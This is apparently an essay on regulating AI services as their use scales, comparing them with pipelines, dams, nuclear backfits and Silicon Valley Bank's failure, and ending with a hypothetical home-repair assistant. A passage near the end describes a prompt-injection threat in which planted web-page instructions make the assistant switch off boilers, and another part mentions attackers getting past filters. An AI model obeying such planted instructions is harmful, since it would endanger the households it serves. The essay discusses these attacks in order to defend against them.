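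An AI service can also gain abilities, whereas the gas in a pipeline does not become more explosive. The triggers for pipelines, dams and roads depend on what happens around them, so if a new model could write malware, a rule copied from them might not apply until more people signed up. Lawmakers would have to add a trigger based on capability.

An AI company usually wants the growth that makes its service riskier, while a dam owner rarely wants the development downstream that makes a dam more hazardous. *The hazard classification of a dam can change over time (hazard creep)* suggests that owners could buy the land below their dams, or rights over it, to keep it empty. An AI provider can limit its exposure much more cheaply by closing sign-ups for a month. This difference strengthens the case for making the provider pay for stronger safeguards.

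Users have more choice than people living below a dam, since they can stop using a chatbot they dislike. That weakens the provider's duty a little for risks users understand, but users cannot inspect the provider's filters, and some victims never used the service.

### Easy upgrades without an engineering formula

A provider can change the filter on a hosted AI service in a day, so it has fewer excuses for delay than a pipeline operator that has to dig up a pipe. This strengthens the case for a duty to upgrade safeguards, except for open models that users run themselves.

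A provider can install an improvement quickly only after developing it. For example, OpenAI's improvements to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress required retraining and help from clinicians. A retrained model can also get worse at something the provider did not test. A deadline of days may therefore be fair for installing an existing filter, but a provider that has to develop one needs longer and may have to limit the service in the meantime.

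AI has no agreed formula, which is a harder problem. PHMSA explains that the pipeline rules adapt Barlow's formula, which relates the pressure in a pipe to the stress in its steel. Regulators added a design factor, which is a policy choice because no equation could determine how much safety margin people living nearby should have.

Lawmakers could make a similar choice for AI, for example by requiring the rate of dangerous answers to halve each time use doubles. But nobody can calculate from a model's design how often it will give a dangerous answer.

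For common mistakes, a provider can measure the rate instead. If a test of *n* answers contains no dangerous one, the provider can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, because a model with that rate would pass only about one such test in twenty:

(1 − 3/*n*)^*n* ≈ 0.05

To show that fewer than one answer in 2 million is dangerous, the provider would need about 6 million test answers, none of them dangerous. A model that only just met this limit would fail the test 19 times in 20, so the provider would need a model well below the limit to pass reliably. This gives the public a margin of safety.

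The test works only if its questions resemble real ones and the provider can recognize a dangerous answer. Providers can learn little from it about catastrophes that depend on a few skilled attackers. For these, Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it is "probably infeasible to mathematically guarantee the real-world safety of an AI system". The company hoped that safety cases could at least help show that the probability of catastrophe is below some limit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to older safety-critical industries.

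The lack of a formula weakens the case for a precise numerical duty, especially for catastrophic risks. It is a weaker objection to having any duty at all, since California's courts have judged for decades whether traffic makes a road dangerous without a formula for deciding it.

### Attackers, prices and borders

Unlike corrosion in a pipeline, people who attack an AI service adapt to its defenses. A filter that blocks every known attack one month may fail the next, even if the provider has changed nothing. This strengthens the case for a continuing duty and makes one successful test weaker evidence of lasting safety. A provider also cannot publish every detail of its defenses, because attackers could use the details to get around them, so whoever checks the defenses needs confidential access.

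Banks are a closer comparison than pipelines because, as with AI, their safety depends on how people react. A bank that looks sound can fail if its depositors all try to withdraw their money at once.

Utilities and AI companies also pay for upgrades differently. Regulators often set a utility's prices so that customers cover the reasonable cost of an upgrade, plus a return for investors. An AI provider has no guarantee of recovering its costs and may lose customers if it raises prices. This weakens the case for expensive requirements that bind only one company, though less so if the company's income grows with use. Irrigation companies that own dams often have no such guarantee either, but are still expected by law to upgrade.

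According to the article on hazard creep, the cost of responding to a dam failure can exceed the owner's resources and fall on taxpayers. The same could happen after a failure at a very large AI service, which is a reason to require safeguards beforehand even if the provider cannot pass on their full cost.

Foreign competition weakens the case further. A town cannot easily switch to gas from a country with laxer rules, but a person can often open a foreign chatbot in seconds. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying a duty to every company that serves people in their country, as the European Union does with large platforms. They would still struggle to enforce it against a foreign company with no local staff or assets.

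Banks also compete across borders, and regulators responded by agreeing on common minimum standards through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. AI regulators could try something similar, but a mistake in a common standard can spread to every country that adopts it. The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons* quotes Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, complaining that international bodies relied on "incomplete reports compiled quickly" after a bank failure in 2023.

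### Reducing the service during an upgrade

Lowering a pipeline's pressure can affect every customer on the line, but an AI provider can restrict a service much more precisely. It can turn off one function, limit new accounts or require approval for risky actions while everyone else continues to use the service. It can also slow its own research, as OpenAI did in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

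An AI provider that cannot make a function safe in time can still protect people by restricting it. This strengthens the case for a duty more than any other difference between AI and these industries. A bank has no equivalent in a crisis, since limiting withdrawals would probably frighten more depositors.

Restrictions can still do harm. Switching off a hospital's AI assistant mid-shift could hurt patients, so the provider would have to warn the hospital and keep essential functions running where it safely can.

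### The nuclear test for upgrades

Engineers keep learning about accidents during the decades a reactor runs, so American nuclear law has rules for when regulators can demand changes to a licensed plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls such a change a "backfit". eCFR's *Backfitting* gives the rule, 10 CFR 50.109, as it stood in mid-July 2026. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that in the same month the NRC proposed rewriting much of its reactor regulations and aimed to have a final version ready for review around the end of the year.

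The test has two main branches:

1. If a change is necessary for adequate protection of the public, the NRC must require it. ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* reports a court ruling that the commission may not consider cost in deciding what protection is adequate.
2. For other safety improvements, the NRC must show that the change would substantially increase protection and that its direct and indirect costs are justified.

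A third kind of change brings a plant into line with rules or commitments that already apply to it. The NRC doesn't weigh the costs of these changes either, according to its *Backfitting Guidelines*. If several methods would achieve compliance or adequate protection, the plant's owner can ordinarily choose among them. In an emergency, the commission can order a change first and document its reasons later.

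Costs include the income lost while a plant is shut down. The commission also considers whether a change would make the plant more complicated to run, since an added safety system can create new problems.

The burden of proof for a new requirement is on the regulator. The NRC once proposed requiring nuclear plants to be able to estimate radiation doses from several sources at once after a severe accident. A commenter objected that the agency had not shown a substantial safety gain that justified the cost. According to the NRC's *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment*, the commission agreed that its justification was insufficient and removed the requirement.

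Suppose a health chatbot's advice causes 200 serious injuries a year, each valued at $1 million. A filter that costs $30 million a year, including the value of the harmless requests it blocks, would prevent 80 of them. It would pass both Learned Hand's formula and the backfit test, because it would prevent $80 million of harm and cut injuries by 40%. A warning screen that costs $1 million a year would prevent two injuries, or $2 million of harm. It would pass Hand's formula but probably fail the backfit test, because a 1% reduction in injuries is hardly substantial.

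If use grew fiftyfold, the screen would prevent 100 injuries a year, still 1% of the total. Lawmakers copying the test would have to decide whether "substantial" refers to the share of injuries prevented or the number. The number is better for a scaling duty, because preventing 100 injuries benefits the public just as much however many others occur. If the share counted instead, a provider could omit dozens of cheap improvements that would together prevent a lot of harm.

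The adequate protection rule would matter most for extreme dangers. If a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, a regulator might decide that no service may offer it without strong filters. A provider that could not afford them would have to withdraw the model or remove that ability. But someone would first have to define adequate protection for AI, which would be difficult and politically contentious.

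The burden of proof should probably also be different for AI, with the provider having to show why a promising safeguard isn't worth its cost. The NRC has already reviewed a licensee's plant in detail, so the licensee has a fair claim to some stability in its requirements. Most AI services have had no such review, the provider holds most of the evidence, and use could double while the regulator prepared its analysis.

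### How Silicon Valley Bank outgrew its supervision

American banks already face stricter rules as their assets grow. Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors, and its supervisors did not apply those rules as quickly as it grew.

Silicon Valley Bank's assets rose from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, according to *Key Takeaways*, part of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the bank's failure. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* reports that they grew 271% from the end of 2018 to the end of 2021, compared with 29% for the whole industry. At that average rate, its assets doubled every 19 months, about half as fast as ChatGPT did in 2024 and 2025.

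The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review supplies most of these dates:

| Date | SVB's growth and supervision |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | The Federal Reserve raises the threshold for its large-bank supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets |
| February 2021 | SVB moves into large-bank supervision |
| March 2021 | A new supervisory team starts to form, growing from about 8 people to 20 |
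| June 2021 | SVB's average assets pass $100 billion, which brings stricter rules with long transition periods |
| July 2022 | Enhanced standards for managing risk begin to apply, and SVB repeatedly fails its own tests of whether it could survive a shortage of cash |
| August 2022 | Supervisors downgrade the bank for the first time since 2017 |
| March 2023 | Depositors withdraw more than $40 billion in a day, and the bank fails |
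| 2024 | SVB's first stress test by its supervisors would have taken place |

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed "a textbook case of mismanagement by the bank" but also faulted its own supervisors.

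Scheduled supervision hours for Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) fell by more than 40% from 2017 to 2020, although the bank was growing. Its satisfactory ratings as a smaller bank also made the supervisors who took over as it grew slower to downgrade it. One of SVB's directors told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth. SVB failed 21 months after passing $100 billion in assets. The European Union's strictest duties took about as long to apply to ChatGPT after it passed their threshold.

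It is less clear that applying the new rules sooner would have saved SVB. Under the pre-2019 rules, SVB would have been about 9% short of its required liquid assets in December 2022, and according to the review, this might have made it act sooner. But the Federal Reserve found that SVB already held enough to meet the reduced liquidity rule due to apply from late 2023, so that rule would not have required it to hold more. The Congressional Research Service (2023) also reports an argument that general supervision of all banks was more likely to catch SVB's problems than the special rules for large ones.

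A newer outside review supports that argument. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* explains that the earlier review was internal, quick and limited in scope. The consulting firm Starling reported its first findings in September 2026. According to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, Starling concluded that supervisors knew or should have known of the main weaknesses by March 2022, and blamed their delay on a culture of risk aversion and unclear authority, not on the looser rules introduced from 2018.

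The new review's findings suit Bowman, who had long called for it and also wants to update the size thresholds for banks. But both reviews found that supervisors saw serious problems and acted too slowly. By Bowman's count, they sent SVB 54 formal demands for attention from 2019 until it failed, none of which addressed its central financial risks. A law that required an AI regulator to review a fast-growing service could fail in the same way if nobody had to act on the results.

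### The choices a scaling duty has to make

Lawmakers would first have to choose a trigger. A fixed number is easy to check but can become outdated. Bowman's colleagues will consider adjusting their dollar thresholds every five years, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). ChatGPT has not existed that long. A trigger set at each doubling of use since the last review would adjust automatically, but it would need a minimum size to exempt a service growing from 500 to 1,000 users. Measuring size alone also failed to reveal the danger in SVB's deposits, so new abilities and risky uses need separate triggers.

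Lawmakers would also have to choose between forecast and actual figures. SVB's main threshold used average assets, which lag behind a growing bank. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the central bank's inspector general, recommended that supervisors of large banks look at forward-looking risks as well as financial indicators. If a provider needs *d* months to prepare for *N* users and doubles every *T* months, it should start when it has

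*N* / 2^(*d*/*T*)

users. For a service that doubles every nine months and needs three months to prepare, that is 79% of *N*. Because forecasts can be wrong, and a provider might understate its own, the forecast could start the preparation while the actual count sets the final deadline.

The deadline should be short where a safeguard already exists or the provider can restrict the service. Longer transition periods suit physical work, but at Silicon Valley Bank they delayed important requirements until after the bank had failed.

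The law could let a provider strengthen its safeguards, restrict the service or withdraw the risky function, as long as its choice met the required standard. Like the nuclear rule, it could exclude cost from decisions about what protection is adequate and allow a cost test for improvements beyond that level.

Finally, someone has to check the provider's work and have the authority to act. Bowman asks about bank supervision, "Who has authority to act?" An AI law could make a restriction automatic when a provider misses a deadline, unless a named official publicly grants a short extension. Automatic rules will sometimes restrict a safe service, but the regulator can lift the restriction as soon as the provider passes the test.

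### A service that triples in six months

Suppose Spanner, the imaginary home-repair assistant, has 5 million users on January 1 and grows by about 20% a month, reaching 15 million on July 1. As before, each user asks two questions a week and one answer in a million is dangerous. Spanner's provider plans to let it operate customers' internet-connected boilers from June 1.

Under a hypothetical law, an AI system must undergo a new review each time its use doubles, and each doubling halves the permitted rate of dangerous answers. The AI system Spanner must therefore give fewer than one dangerous answer in 2 million by the time it reaches 10 million users. Any new ability to control household equipment requires a separate review before release, however many people use it.

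| Date | Users | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| February 1 | 6 million | The forecast shows 10 million users in late April, so the provider starts preparing |
| Late April | 10 million | A new filter fails its test, so the provider restricts answers about gas and wiring |
| Late May | 12 million | An improved filter passes, and the provider lifts the restriction |
| June 1 | 12.5 million | Boiler control fails its security test, so the provider postpones it |
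| July 1 | 15 million | The provider offers boiler control to the first 20,000 homes |

The new filter would cost $8 million a year and halve the number of dangerous answers. If one dangerous answer in 50 causes an injury valued at $1 million, the filter would prevent about five injuries a year at 5 million users and ten at 10 million. It is not worth its cost in January, but it is by late April. Halving the danger is also clearly a substantial improvement.

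An independent tester appointed by the regulator checks 6 million answers and finds several dangerous ones about gas. Stopping new sign-ups would do nothing for existing users. Gas and wiring make up 5% of questions and 80% of dangerous answers, so the provider tells people with such questions to call a qualified engineer instead. Dangerous answers fall from 20 a week to four, and Spanner meets the standard while the provider fixes its filter. If the provider had refused to restrict anything, the regulator would have imposed the restriction automatically.

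The law treats boiler control as a question of adequate protection, because an attacker who planted instructions on a web page might turn off the heating in thousands of homes during a freeze. The provider must block Spanner's access to each boiler's own safety cutoff, ask users to confirm every command and limit how many boilers Spanner can switch off in an hour. It must take these measures even if they are expensive.

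On June 1 the tester gets a command through without the user's confirmation. Postponing the launch costs the provider some sales but harms nobody who already relies on the function. After the repair, the provider starts with a small group of homes. If attackers find another way in, it can withdraw the function the same day, and customers can go back to the wall controls.

If the law had given the provider three months, starting only when Spanner reached 10 million users, the deadline would have been in late July. By then, at the same rate of growth, Spanner would have had about 17 million users and could have been giving about 35 dangerous answers a week.

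Even under the invented law, Spanner could give up to 15 dangerous answers a week on July 1, compared with ten in January, because its next review is not due until it reaches 20 million users. Lawmakers who objected to that increase could require a review after every 50% of growth, but at Spanner's rate of growth, the provider would then face a review roughly every ten weeks.
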